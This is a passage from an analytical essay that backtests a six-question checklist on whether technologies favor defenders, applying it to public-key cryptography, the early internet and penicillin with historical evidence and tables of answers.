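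The same two keys can also produce a signature. Ben applies his private key to a message, and anyone can check the result with his public key, but only Ben could have made it. Diffie and Hellman gave the example of a dishonest stockbroker who forges orders from clients to hide his own trading. If clients signed their orders this way, the broker could check them but not forge them.

In 1976 they had no practical system of paired keys. They did have a way for two people to agree on a key while others listened. With very small numbers, it works like this:

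1. Ann and Ben openly agree on a prime number, 11, and a base, 2.
2. Ann secretly picks 3, works out 2³ = 8 and sends Ben the 8. Ben secretly picks 4, works out 2⁴ = 16, divides by 11 and sends Ann the remainder, 5.
3. Ann raises Ben's 5 to the power of 3 and gets 125, which leaves a remainder of 4 when she divides by 11. Ben raises Ann's 8 to the power of 4 and gets 4,096, which also leaves 4.

Both now have the number 4, which neither of them sent. An eavesdropper who saw the 8 and the 5 has to work out which powers of 2 produced them. That takes seconds when the prime is 11. When the prime is 200 binary digits long, each calculation takes Ann or Ben at most 400 multiplications, while the eavesdropper would have needed about 10³⁰ operations with the best method known in 1976.

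### The secret version at GCHQ

Researchers at GCHQ, the British codebreaking and communications security agency, had the idea first. Ellis recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that the armed forces struggled to manage huge quantities of keys in the 1960s. He came across a 1944 Bell Telephone report on hiding a phone call by having the recipient add noise to the line and then subtract it. From this he saw that a recipient could take part in the scrambling, and in 1970 he proved that secure messages without a shared key were possible in principle. In 1973 his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method, essentially the one that three MIT researchers published in 1977 as RSA. Malcolm Williamson devised the exchange that Ann and Ben used and wrote it up in August 1976.

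These reports could go in a file for the British government but not in one for a foundation, because GCHQ did not begin releasing papers until December 1997 (Times Higher Education, *Going to war over prime numbers*). Baker (2016), in *UK GCHQ finally declassifies Ellis papers on public key crypto*, announced two more by Ellis in March 2016. The history Ellis wrote belongs in neither file because it came years afterward. Secondary accounts can also get the dates wrong. The Defense Department's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* puts the secret work in 1973, so a tester who relied on it would leave Ellis's proof out of a file set in 1972.

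GCHQ's secret work changes the answer to question 3, whether the technology protects people without a central authority. The mathematics was the same, but the answer is yes for the public paper, which offered the method to everyone, and no for GCHQ's version, because GCHQ decided who could use it. The secret work also changes the counterfactual baseline. GCHQ, Diffie and Hellman, and Ralph Merkle, who was working independently on key exchange, all reached versions of the idea within a few years, so without the 1976 paper the world would probably have got public-key cryptography a little later.

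### The answers in 1976

On the public record, the answer to question 1 is clearly yes, because Diffie and Hellman named eavesdropping and forged messages as the hazards. The answer to question 2, whether the benefit is direct, is also yes, but the benefit depends on protecting the directory of public keys from tampering, which Diffie and Hellman called crucial. Anyone who could replace another person's key with their own could read that person's mail.

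On question 4, wide availability favors defenders if the defenders are people sending messages and the attackers are eavesdroppers. The only misuse of a cipher's design that the paper discusses at any length is by a dishonest seller, who could build in a secret weakness and read customers' messages. The paper does not mention criminals hiding from a lawful wiretap.

If the defenders are police and intelligence agencies that need to read other people's messages, the answer is "no verdict". A thorough assessor could have got further by following Diffie and Hellman's reference to David Kahn's history *The Codebreakers* (1967). It tells how American codebreakers read Japanese naval messages before the Battle of Midway, which shows the kind of intelligence governments stood to lose.

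Diffie and Hellman's paper offers unusually strong evidence on question 5, whether defense gains as both sides invest more. Lengthening the prime from 100 to 200 binary digits doubles Ann's work, from 200 multiplications to 400, but raises the eavesdropper's from about 10¹⁵ operations to about 10³⁰. The answer is therefore yes if Ann is the defender, but no if the defender is an agency trying to read her messages. Diffie and Hellman warned that they had no proof the system was secure, and that a fast method for reversing the calculation would break it.

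Mathematicians later found much faster methods, but these are still too slow to break longer keys, and common systems now use primes of 2,048 bits or more. A rater who knows this will worry less about the 1976 warning than a reader at the time should have.

Nobody in the file considered catastrophic misuse, so the answer to question 6 is "no verdict".

### The fight over exports

By 1996 the US government had long classed encryption as a munition. Companies could easily export software with 40-bit keys, which are short enough that a determined attacker can try them all. Each extra bit doubles the work, so a 56-bit key takes 65,536 times as long to find as a 40-bit key. These keys encrypt the message itself, and public-key cryptography is a way of delivering them.

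Philip Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, in 1991. In *Zimmermann's Senate testimony* (1996), he supported the bill to change the export rules. A month later, in *Impact of Encryption on Law Enforcement and Public Safety* (1996), FBI director Louis Freeh opposed lifting the controls on products that police could not unlock. He described encryption as extremely beneficial in legitimate use but an "unacceptable threat to public safety" in the hands of criminals and terrorists. He cited a drug case in which a telephone encryption device frustrated a wiretap, and the spy Aldrich Ames, whose Soviet handlers told him to encrypt his files.

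Freeh wanted key escrow, in which an outside agent keeps a copy of each key for investigators with legal authority. Escrow would have weakened the "yes" answer to question 3, because users would have depended on the agent to protect their keys.

The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) is the best document from the time. Its committee concluded that the advantages of wider use of cryptography outweighed the disadvantages, and that widespread use was inevitable in the long run. It recommended gradually relaxing export controls without abolishing them. Thirteen of the 16 members had security clearances, and those 13 judged that the debate did not depend on classified material. Their judgment makes it less likely that secret evidence would have reversed the committee's conclusion, although outsiders could not check this.

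The National Research Council committee also found that criminals had barely begun to use digital voice encryption. Courts authorized only about 1,000 wiretaps a year, and police seized records far more often, so the committee thought encrypted files were arguably a much larger threat to investigations than encrypted calls. Nobody had systematic figures, and Congress did not order officials to collect them until later in 1996.

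The committee used an example to explain why even weak encryption hurts intelligence agencies. In it, one message in 1,000 is interesting, intercepting a message costs $1, and decrypting one costs $10. If only the interesting message is encrypted, finding and reading it costs $1,010. If every message is encrypted, the agency has to decrypt all of them to find it, and the total cost is $11,000.

The table gives the answers from the public files. The first three answers are the same for both groups because they concern the protection and who controls it.

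| Question | People and firms, 1976 | People and firms, 1996 | Police and intelligence, 1976 | Police and intelligence, 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reduces harm? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Directly? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Without a central authority? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4. Wide availability favors defenders? | Yes | Yes | No verdict | No |
| 5. Defense gains as both sides invest? | Yes | No verdict | No | No verdict |
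| 6. Misuse short of catastrophic? | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict |

The answer to Question 4 changed for police and intelligence agencies because by 1996 they had described what they would lose. The answer to Question 5 changed for both groups because the 1976 calculation covered only breaking the cipher, while the 1996 file also covers spies who break into computers and insiders who leak what they are allowed to read. The National Research Council expected investigators to gain more from new technical capabilities than from promoting escrow. Nobody could say which side would gain as both spent more on these other ways of getting information.

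Question 6 stayed at "no verdict" for a new reason. Officials told the committee that hostile governments could use encryption to hide the development of weapons of mass destruction. The sheet has no rule for whether hiding a weapon counts as misuse on the scale of the weapon itself. If it does count, a locked warehouse would also fail question 6, because it can hide a weapon too.

Signatures qualify as defensive much more clearly than secrecy does. The National Research Council found that using cryptography to check identities and detect altered data did not create the same dilemma for police as secrecy did, and it called these uses important for fighting crime. A funder in 1976 could have backed signatures alone. Diffie and Hellman describe a method from Leslie Lamport that signs messages without hiding them, though its basic form made messages about 100 times longer.

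### What happened to secrecy and commerce

In 1996, twenty years after public-key cryptography appeared, cryptography was still among the least used technical safeguards, according to the National Research Council. An outcome label assigned then might have been "neither".

The government dropped most of the export controls in 2000. Sandberg counts them among the less successful attempts to hold back a technology, because code is easy to copy and trade was moving onto the internet. The controls were meant to keep foreign messages readable, but they were still making Americans easier to spy on in 2015, when researchers showed that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using the weak keys the old rules had required.

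The Defense Department says the ideas in the 1976 paper now underlie most of the security protocols in regular use on the internet. Google has reported for several years that more than 90 percent of pages loaded in its Chrome browser are encrypted on most types of device. Signatures also let a phone check that a software update came from the manufacturer before installing it. The check doesn't help if someone tampers with the update before the manufacturer signs it. Intruders did this to the software company SolarWinds in 2020, and as many as 18,000 customers installed the altered update.

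Much of the benefit of public-key cryptography is commerce that would not otherwise have happened, which the outcome label excludes. Without encryption, many people would have paid in shops rather than send their card numbers over the internet, so the harm avoided is smaller than the volume of online trade suggests. The harm avoided still seems large enough to say that public-key cryptography helped people who send messages and payments.

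### Ransomware, described in 1996

Ransomware locks a victim's files and demands money to unlock them. Adam Young and Moti Yung described its modern form in *Cryptovirology*, a paper they presented in May 1996, and built a working prototype. The program carries the attacker's public key. It encrypts the files with a new symmetric key, encrypts that key with the public key and erases the unencrypted copy of the key. An expert who takes the program apart finds only the public key, which can't undo the encryption. A 1989 extortion program didn't use public-key encryption, so experts could recover the files without paying.

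The paper came out two months before the July 1996 assessment date, so the danger of ransomware was knowable by then, though nothing in the 1976 paper hints at it. The policy debate missed it. The closest case in the National Research Council's chapter on access to encrypted data is that of a former finance chief who locked an insurance company's system with a password and demanded a computer he said was his, his last paycheck, a letter of reference and $100. The committee treated this as a problem of lost keys and poor management. A tester would have found ransomware only by collecting computer security papers as well as testimony and government reports.

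The cryptocurrency-tracing company Chainalysis estimated that ransomware victims paid more than $1 billion in 2023 and somewhat less in 2024. These totals leave out the cost of stoppages. In 2021, Colonial Pipeline shut down a major American fuel pipeline after an attack and paid the attackers about $4.4 million. Public-key cryptography is responsible for only part of this harm. Without it, gangs could still encrypt files with ordinary symmetric keys kept on their own servers, though defenders would have a better chance of intercepting the keys. Some gangs don't encrypt files at all and instead threaten to publish stolen ones. Public-key cryptography still made extortion more reliable, so the label for this harm is "helped attackers".

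### What investigators lost

The US courts' annual wiretap figures partly support Freeh's prediction. In 2020, judges authorized roughly 2,400 wiretaps. Investigators encountered encryption in about 400 of them and could read the messages in very few of those. The count leaves out suspects whom police never tried to tap because they expected encryption. It also doesn't show how many crimes went unsolved because of encryption.

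Police found other ways to read encrypted messages, as the National Research Council had expected. In 2020, French and Dutch police announced they had infiltrated EncroChat, an encrypted phone network popular with criminals, and had been reading its messages. For investigators, the label is "helped attackers" because they lost access they once had, though the loss was less complete than Freeh had feared. For intelligence agencies, the label is "contested" because the evidence that would settle it is mostly secret.

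### Did the criteria pass?

The sheet has no weights for its questions, so the table compares two simple ways to turn the 1996 answers into a prediction. One counts every yes and no equally, and the other uses only question 4.

| Defender and harm | Outcome label | All answers equally | Question 4 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and firms facing eavesdropping and forgery | Helped defenders | Correct | Correct |
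| People and firms facing ransom demands | Helped attackers | Wrong | Wrong |
| Police who can't read evidence | Helped attackers | Wrong | Correct |
| Intelligence agencies that can't read foreign messages | Contested | Can't score | Can't score |

The 1976 answers give the same results, except that question 4 yields no prediction for police. The criteria therefore passed the backtest for the protection that Diffie and Hellman set out to provide, but a rule that always predicts "helped defenders" would have passed too.

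If the tester had found Young and Yung's paper, the answer for ransom demands might have been "no verdict", since question 4 would have had to cover a new kind of attacker. Question 4 looks like the most useful question for police, but giving it extra weight because it worked here would be overfitting.

The harder problem for a funder is that the labels conflict. William Reinsch, an under secretary of commerce, told senators in *New Directions in Commercial Encryption Policy* (1996) that the government had to balance law enforcement, national security, and commercial and privacy interests. The National Research Council's committee weighed the same interests and favored wider use of encryption. It had to decide how much protecting a trade secret mattered compared with being able to read a wiretap, and none of the six questions helps with that.

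## The internet, judged before and after it opened to the public

The internet is a general-purpose technology, meaning that people use it for a very wide range of tasks and build further inventions on it. Sandberg thinks such technologies are hard to evaluate in advance because their effects are unpredictable and often mix good and bad. The internet has never had a fairly narrow set of uses, as public-key cryptography did, so it is a harder test of the six-question sheet.

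This case also has two assessment dates. In May 1974, Vinton Cerf and Robert Kahn published a design for joining separate computer networks, with partial funding from ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. In April 1995, the US National Science Foundation closed the backbone network it had funded, which barred purely commercial traffic, and private carriers took over.

### The nuclear war story

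Question 1 depends on what a technology is for. The ARPANET, which grew into the internet, was a research network, and the popular story that the Pentagon built it to send orders after a nuclear attack is wrong. TIME's *First Nation in Cyberspace* opened with a version of that story in 1993. In *ARPAnet and nuclear survivability*, Chiappa (2009) complained that people have trouble distinguishing three systems with different goals: the ARPANET, the internet and an earlier proposal by Paul Baran.

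Baran, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, was planning for nuclear war. *On Distributed Communications* (Baran, 1964) described a mesh of several hundred stations for the US Air Force. Each station would pass along small blocks of data and use passing traffic to determine which routes still worked, so the network could route around whatever the enemy had destroyed. Cerf later recalled that the Defense Communications Agency rejected the idea as unimplementable or uninteresting.

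The ARPANET, which connected its first computers in 1969, was meant to let people share databases, programs and hardware, as Kahn's *Resource-Sharing Computer Communications Networks* (1972) describes. Computers were very expensive, and *A Brief History of the Internet* (Leiner, Cerf and colleagues, 1999) explains that connecting users to distant machines cost far less than duplicating them. A footnote in an earlier edition, published by the Internet Society in 1997, says the RAND study started the "false rumor" that the ARPANET was related to building a network resistant to nuclear war.

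*When the words Internet was design to survive a nuclear war appeared* (Crocker, 2019) contains recollections from several people who worked on the network. Alex McKenzie, who had run its control center, said the switching machines had rugged cabinets to protect them from careless staff and curious graduate students. One student in Hawaii crashed an unprotected machine every day by tapping its power supply for his own project. McKenzie added that the leased telephone lines passed through a small number of offices, so destroying a few major cities would probably have cut most of the lines.

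The numbers support him. Baran measured redundancy as the number of links per station, and found that a network with a redundancy of about three could withstand extremely heavy attacks. Each link joins two stations, so a redundancy of three gives each station about six neighbors. The ARPANET's switching machines had two or three. In 2017, Crocker asked Larry Roberts, who had planned the ARPANET, about nuclear survival, and Roberts replied that he would have had to connect each machine to four others, which is still a redundancy of only two by Baran's measure.

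The story is partly true, though. Steve Lukasik, who directed ARPA for several of those years, told Crocker that mentioning survivability had helped him defend the network's funding. Survivability also became a real goal once Cerf and Kahn started work on the internet. Cerf commissioned a test in which Strategic Air Command aircraft carried radios that reconnected the ARPANET after his team had broken it into fragments.

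### How the purpose changes the answers

Baran's network gets a yes on question 1 because he named the hazard, enemy attack, and showed how the network would reduce the damage. A tester working for the Defense Department could also cite a secret 1971 study, which found that a small part of the Soviet arsenal could disable the military's worldwide command system. The National Security Archive's *Declassified Pentagon History Provides Hair-Raising Scenarios of U.S. Vulnerabilities to Nuclear Attack* describes the study.

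Question 2 also gets a yes if the purpose was to keep stations able to communicate with one another, as Baran wrote. But Bellovin (2005), in *Nuclear survivability*, quotes Willis Ware, a RAND manager at the time, as saying that Baran wanted a minimal one-way link to get out the "go-code", the order to launch. On Ware's account the answer is no, because a launch order that is sure to arrive protects a country only by deterring attack. Bellovin adds that Baran's own attitude was a bit different.

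The answer to question 3 is no. Baran's network had no central control point, but its protection would still have depended on a central authority, because the Air Force would have owned the network and decided who could connect.

Baran provides good evidence that the answer to question 5 is yes, at least for the links, because defense gains as both sides invest more. To cut a network in two, an attacker has to break every link that crosses the middle. Baran calculated that with 32 such links, and weapons that each have an even chance of destroying their target, the attacker needs 288 weapons, or nine per link, to have a better than 90 percent chance of success. The exact chance is about 94 percent. If both sides double their spending, to 64 links and 576 weapons, it falls to about 88 percent. The stations are as vulnerable as before, and Baran noted that if an attack destroys half of them,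 no network can do better than connect the other half.

Most of these answers don't apply to the internet as designed in 1974. *A Protocol for Packet Network Intercommunication* (Cerf and Kahn, 1974) describes a way to share computing resources across networks with different owners. It mentions encryption as a reason a block of data might get longer on the way. Sharing computing resources doesn't reduce a hazard, so question 1 gets a no and question 2 gets "no verdict". Question 3 also gets "no verdict", because the ARPANET belonged to the government while the design allowed for many owners, and nothing in the file shows who could have refused whom.

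A tester who added Lukasik's arguments for funding the network would answer yes to question 1. Lukasik's recollection can't go in the file because it dates from decades later, but a budget statement from the early 1970s could. The network can therefore look defensive or not depending on whether the tester finds the engineers' papers or the agency's budget requests.

### A warning from 1973

The best evidence on question 4 in the 1974 file is *The Stockings Were Hung by the Chimney with Care* (Metcalfe, 1973), a short note that Bob Metcalfe, a researcher at Xerox, sent to other ARPANET users just before Christmas. He warned that people were using passwords such as their first names or their computer's name spelled backward. Anyone with the right telephone number could dial into the network without identifying themselves, and people posted the numbers freely. In the preceding weeks, somebody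 had crashed at least two major computers under suspicious circumstances, and two high-school students in Los Angeles had obtained the master password to a third.

The network had given intruders a way in but the computer centers no new way to keep them out. Better passwords would only have brought the centers closer to the safety they had before they connected. The answer to question 4 is therefore no, although it rests mostly on one page. The answer to question 6 is yes because crashed computers are far less severe than mass death. Question 5 gets "no verdict" because nobody discussed how the contest between intruders and defenders would change as both sides spent more.

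### After the Morris worm

On November 2, 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the internet. It got in through flaws in common software and by guessing passwords. It copied itself far more often than Morris intended, which slowed machines to a halt. The usual estimate of 6,000 infected computers, about a tenth of the internet, began as a guess. The US General Accounting Office estimated the damage at between $100,000 and $10 million.

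A friend of Morris used the same network the worm was spreading on to send out anonymous instructions for stopping it. By then the worm had clogged the network and many administrators had disconnected their machines, so few people saw the message in time.

Careless passwords were not the only weakness. Bellovin (1989) described "serious security flaws" in the internet's basic rules for exchanging data, which would remain even if every programmer followed them perfectly. For example, some computers accepted the address on a message as proof of who sent it, but an attacker could forge the address. He also proposed defenses, including encryption. In 1991, the National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* warned that a future terrorist might be able to do more damage with a keyboard than with a bomb.

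Question 4 gets "no verdict". A tester could reasonably answer no from the evidence above, but the incident counts are mixed. After the worm, ARPA set up a center at Carnegie Mellon University to coordinate responses to attacks. The center recorded 132 incidents in 1989 and 2,340 in 1994, nearly 18 times as many. Over the same five years, the number of computers on the internet grew about 25-fold, from roughly 130,000 to 3.2 million, so incidents per computer fell by more than a quarter. Reports to one center are a poor measure of all attacks, and the file doesn't show which trend to believe.

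Question 5 gets the same answer, since nobody could tell whether defenders were close to finding most of the flaws in software that kept changing. Question 6 still gets a yes because, although the council's keyboard warning was alarming, an ordinary bomb falls far short of the sheet's threshold.

The other answers depend on what people were doing with the internet by then. In 1994, scientists started ProMED, an email list for reporting disease outbreaks. Based on ProMED, the answer to question 1 is yes, because early reports can reduce the harm from an epidemic. The answer to question 2 is no, because the reports help only if health officials act on them. The answer to question 3 is yes, because anyone with an email account could subscribe.

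The 1993 TIME article could mislead a tester who chooses evidence for the 1995 file by date alone. The rule admits the article because it appeared before the assessment date, and a tester who trusts its account of the Pentagon's motives could answer yes to questions 1 and 2.

| Question | Baran's network, 1964 | Internet, 1974 | Internet, 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reduces harm? | Yes | No | Yes |
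| 2. Directly? | Yes (no on Ware's account) | No verdict | No |
| 3. Without a central authority? | No | No verdict | Yes |
| 4. Wide availability favors defenders? | No verdict | No | No verdict |
| 5. Defense gains as both sides invest? | Yes | No verdict | No verdict |
| 6. Misuse short of catastrophic? | No verdict | Yes | Yes |
| Definite answers | 4 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

### Is the internet harder to judge?

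The internet gets three definite answers in 1974 and four in 1995, though Sandberg's warning might lead a tester to expect mostly blanks. Public-key cryptography got four or five, so the number of blanks differs little between the two technologies.

The answers themselves are less informative, though. A technology with thousands of uses will nearly always have one that reduces some hazard, so the yes on question 1 in 1995 was almost guaranteed. The yes on question 6 is weak evidence for any technology. Questions 4 and 5 bear most directly on who gains, and both were blank by 1995. Counting every answer equally would predict that the internet would help attackers based on the 1974 answers and defenders based on the 1995 answers, but neither prediction deserves much confidence.

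The internet's slow spread did not make it easier to judge, although Sandberg expects slow spread to help. Between 1974 and 1995 people saw a worm and thousands of break-ins, yet the tester's answer to question 4 went from "no" to "no verdict", because reported incidents rose while the number per computer fell. The 1995 file also included a protective use, ProMED's outbreak reports, that nothing in the 1974 file suggested.

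Even the ARPANET's builders had trouble foreseeing its uses. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that Severo Ornstein, an engineer at the company that won the contract to build the network, read the request for bids and told his boss, "I can't see what one would want such a thing for." According to Leiner and colleagues, the ARPANET's developers wrote its first email program in 1972 because they needed an easy way to coordinate. Email was the network's largest application for more than a decade. The outbreak reports of 1994 depended on email, so a forecaster in 1969 would have had to predict both an application that nobody had planned and its use for reporting outbreaks.

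### Losses and protection since 1995

Estimates of the harm vary widely. People who reported internet crimes to the FBI in 2024 claimed losses of $16.6 billion. The White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated that malicious cyber activity cost the American economy between $57 billion and $109 billion in 2016. A 2018 report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the security company McAfee put the worldwide cost of cybercrime at nearly $600 billion a year. The White House estimated that the Russian military's 2017 NotPetya attack alone caused about $10 billion in damage.

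These figures measure different things. The FBI's total includes more than $6 billion in investment fraud, some of which swindlers would have committed by telephone without the internet. In 2011, Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft pointed out a further problem with surveys. If one person in a survey of 1,000 claims to have lost $50,000, scaling up the answer to 200 million adults adds $10 billion to the national estimate.

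The total should also include spending on defense, which can be much larger than what criminals take. Ross Anderson and colleagues estimated in 2012 that the network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam earned its owners about $2.7 million in 2010, while the world probably spent more than $1 billion on preventing spam.

Protective uses are even harder to add up. In February 2003, many doctors outside China first learned of the disease later named SARS from a ProMED message. On January 11, 2020, scientists posted the genome of the new coronavirus online, and within two days Moderna and US government researchers had settled on a vaccine design. In May 2020, about 35 percent of employed Americans reported working from home because of the pandemic, which many of them could not have done without the internet.

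Putting a dollar value on the genome's publication requires knowing how much later the vaccines would have come without it. A study in *The Lancet Infectious Diseases* estimated that Covid vaccines prevented more than 14 million deaths in their first year. On the crude assumption that those deaths were spread evenly over the year, a one-day delay would have led to about 40,000 more deaths and a one-week delay to about 270,000. American regulators value preventing a death at roughly $10 million. Even at a tenth of that, the difference between a day and a week is worth $230 billion. The uncertainty about this one benefit is therefore larger than many estimates of the total harm, and about twice the council's highest estimate of what cyberattacks cost the American economy in a year.

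The National Research Council's *Lessons from History* (1999) gives related reasons why the benefits of government computing research are difficult, if not impossible, to measure. Much of the output is intangible, the benefits can take decades to appear, and some depend on other inventions. What would have happened without the internet is just as uncertain. The council credits the ARPANET's early users with giving the internet's protocols a lead over competing ones, so without those users people might have used a different network. France's Minitel, run by the state telephone company, was in millions of homes by the end of the 1980s. Networks like it might have had fewer anonymous intruders and more official surveillance, and nobody knows how much harm that would have caused.

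The outcome label for the internet as a whole is therefore "contested". Someone persuaded by Tabarrok's argument might prefer "neither", but the losses and benefits are both too large and too uncertain to assume they cancel out. The outcome is easier to label for owners of connected computers facing remote intruders. For them, the internet helped attackers, because an intruder who once had to enter the building could now break in from another country. By that label, question 4 gave the right result in 1974 and no result in 1995.

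### Was "no verdict" the right answer?

One defense of the 1995 result is that the sheet worked properly. The documents contained evidence for both sides, the internet's effects depended on decisions nobody had made yet, and people still don't agree on the total after thirty more years of evidence. A confident answer would have been a guess, and it might have done harm. A funder who believed that the internet favored attackers could have held back the network that later carried the coronavirus genome.

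The other view is that a test for whether to speed up a technology should be useful when the stakes are highest, and the internet probably changed more lives than anything else the sheet might have judged in 1995. The National Science Foundation also had to either keep running its backbone or hand the traffic to private carriers, and "no verdict" would in practice have meant carrying on with the existing plan.

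The sheet is easier to defend for the internet as a whole, because no rewording of question 4 would have produced an answer from that file, and a tester shouldn't count honest uncertainty as an error. But a funder who stopped there would have missed a smaller decision that the sheet could have helped with. Bellovin had shown in 1989 that computers trusted addresses an attacker could forge. A project to let computers check who sent a message would have got a yes on questions 1 and 2, because it names a hazard and acts on it directly. It would probably have got a yes on question 4 too, since such checks help the people being deceived far more than the forgers. Cerf and Kahn couldn't have used public-key cryptography for this in 1974 because nobody had published it, but by 1995 it had been public for 19 years.

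That example is easier to choose with hindsight, even though the warning was published six years before the assessment date. Preventing forged addresses would also have solved only part of the problem, because much of the later damage came from deceived people, stolen passwords and flawed programs. An attacker with a real password, for example, doesn't need to forge an address.

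## Antibiotics, judged in 1945

Antibiotics should be the easiest of the four cases. They kill disease-causing bacteria or stop them from growing, and almost nobody doubts that they have saved a great many lives. If a set of questions gave the wrong result for antibiotics, it would be hard to trust its results for other technologies.

The assessment covers penicillin and the similar drugs that people expected to follow it, as of the end of December 1945. Wartime secrecy around penicillin had just ended, and scientists, governments and drug companies were working out how widely to distribute the drug and on what terms. On December 11, Alexander Fleming, who had discovered penicillin, warned about resistant bacteria in his Nobel lecture.

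### Penicillin as a military secret

In 1928, a mould contaminated one of Fleming's plates of staphylococci, common bacteria that infect wounds, and the bacteria near it began to dissolve. In *Penicillin*, Fleming (1945) recalled that few people paid attention when he published the finding. He and his colleagues were bacteriologists, not chemists, and couldn't concentrate the unstable substance the mould produced. Howard Florey and Ernst Chain succeeded and published their first results in 1940.

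Penicillin was at first so scarce that doctors extracted it from patients' urine and reused it, according to *Technology transfer, intellectual property, and the fight for the soul of WHO*. The US government ran a secret program to mass-produce it and forced companies to license their penicillin patents to the state. *What's in a Name?*, a history of antibacterial drugs, attributes the breakthrough in production to a higher-yielding species of mould, a feed made from a corn-processing by-product, and brewers' experience with fermentation. *Antibiotic Resistance and the Biology of History* traces some of the know-how to Pfizer, which had been growing mould since 1919 to make citric acid, an ingredient in soft drinks. More than twenty drug companies joined the effort, and a major aim was to have enough penicillin for the Normandy landings of June 1944, according to the biographical article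 *Alexander Fleming*.

The Allies tried to keep penicillin from Germany. In February 1942, the Nazis asked a Dutch fungus collection for its strain of the penicillin mould. *The Discovery of Penicillin* describes how the director, Johanna Westerdijk, couldn't refuse and sent a strain that made no penicillin. French scientists did the same in early 1944. These deceptions may have mattered less than they seem to, because Germany may already have had the mould. Fleming had sent a culture to a Dr. H. Schmidt in Germany in the 1930s, according to *What's in a Name?*, and the 1942 letter asked the Dutch to send theirs to a Dr. Schmidt. It was probably harder to copy the American method of growing the mould in tanks than to get the mould itself.

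In 1943, a file for the US government would have been very different from one for a private foundation. By December 1945, Fleming could describe the American factories in a public lecture, so one file can serve both.

### Fleming's note of warning

Fleming's lecture is mostly history and optimism, but near the end he spent two paragraphs warning about underdosing. Penicillin was practically non-poisonous, so doctors had little reason to fear giving too much, but giving too little could leave bacteria alive and resistant. Researchers could easily produce resistant microbes this way in the laboratory, and he said the same had occasionally happened in the body.

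Fleming illustrated this with the invented case of Mr. X, who has a sore throat, buys some penicillin and takes too little to kill the streptococci that cause it. He then infects his wife with the surviving bacteria. She gets pneumonia, penicillin fails to cure it, and she dies. Fleming concluded, "If you use penicillin, use enough."

A tester who set the date a month earlier would lose the story in Fleming's lecture but could still find the problem of resistance. Researchers had documented a resistant strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli* in 1940, according to *Vaccine Evolution and Its Application to Fight Modern Threats*.

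A rater who knows how resistance later developed will probably give Fleming's warning too much credit. He blamed careless patients who treated themselves. He didn't mention hospitals or farms, where much of the resistance later arose, and nobody in 1945 knew that bacteria could pass resistance to other species. Doctors have also yet to find a penicillin-resistant strain of the bacterium that causes strep throat, which was his own example.

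### The six answers

| Question | Without the evidence of resistance | With it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reduces harm? | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Directly? | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Without a central authority? | No verdict | No verdict |
| 4. Wide availability favors defenders? | Yes | Yes, less firmly |
| 5. Defense gains as both sides invest? | Yes | No verdict |
| 6. Misuse short of catastrophic? | Yes | Yes |

Question 1 is simple, because the hazard is bacterial disease and the sheet includes natural hazards.

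The file contains an excellent experiment on question 2. Fleming put staphylococci into human blood, where white blood cells killed about 95 percent of them. When he added phenol, a standard antiseptic, at one part in 600, all the bacteria grew, because phenol at that strength destroyed the white cells but didn't stop the bacteria. Crude penicillin stopped the bacteria completely at dilutions of up to one part in 1,000, and did the white cells no more harm than the fluid in which the mould had grown. A tester who knew only that phenol kills bacteria would have answered yes for phenol too, and been wrong about its use inside the body.

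On question 3, the answer during the war would have been no, because governments controlled the supply. The evidence from late 1945 doesn't settle who would control it next. An international agreement after the war divided the patent rights among the firms and gave the US and British governments free licenses, but scientists who wanted to spread penicillin worldwide didn't know how the companies would enforce their patents. Fleming's warning doesn't change the answer, but it makes a yes look less welcome, because he expected the danger to come when penicillin could be "bought by anyone in the shops", which is the kind of access that would make the answer yes.

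The answer to question 4 is yes if the defenders are patients and the attackers are bacteria. Access to antibiotics can cure patients, and bacteria gain from wide use only by becoming resistant. Fleming thought people could prevent resistance by taking enough of the drug, so a careful reader in 1945 would probably still have answered yes.

Only the answer to question 5 changes. Fleming expected another new drug, streptomycin, to enter ordinary medicine, thought chemists might remove penicillin's disadvantages, and noted that many other substances had yet to be investigated. More spending seemed likely to protect against more kinds of infection. But each resistant strain is a new gap in the defense, and Garfinkel and Dafoe's model doesn't allow for new gaps. Nothing in the file showed whether chemists could replace drugs faster than bacteria became resistant to them.

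The answer to question 6 is yes. The worst misuse described in the lecture kills one person. *Sir Howard Florey* (1945) records a speaker who congratulated the laureates at the Nobel banquet and said of penicillin, "It cannot kill a mouse, though it can heal a man."

### Why the benefit wears off

A large population of bacteria usually includes a few that happen to resist a drug, and the drug removes their competitors. The bacteria don't learn to resist it, although Fleming wrote that a weak dose would "educate" the streptococci.

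Suppose an infection contains 100 million bacteria, 10 of them resistant. A weak course of treatment kills 99.9 percent of the ordinary bacteria and none of the resistant ones, and the survivors then multiply back to 100 million.

| After | Resistant share of the bacteria |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1 in 10 million |
| First course | 1 in 10,000 |
| Second course | 9 percent |
| Third course | 99 percent |

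A stronger dose would help this patient if it killed all the ordinary bacteria and the immune system dealt with the 10 resistant ones. The wider problem would remain, because antibiotics also reach the harmless bacteria in the gut and on the skin, where resistant ones multiply too. So total use matters as well as the size of each dose.

Bacteria become resistant through mutation or by acquiring genes from other bacteria. According to Our World in Data, a research publisher, viruses can carry these genes between bacteria, one cell can pass them directly to another, or a cell can pick up loose DNA. Resistance can also slow growth, since a cell that makes drug-destroying enzymes has less energy left to grow. Resistant strains may therefore become less common where people stop using a drug, though they don't always.

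By the late 1960s, more than 80 percent of *Staphylococcus aureus* strains resisted penicillin, according to *Vaccine Evolution and Its Application to Fight Modern Threats*. Chemists had introduced a replacement, methicillin, around 1960, and British researchers reported staphylococci resistant to it in 1961.

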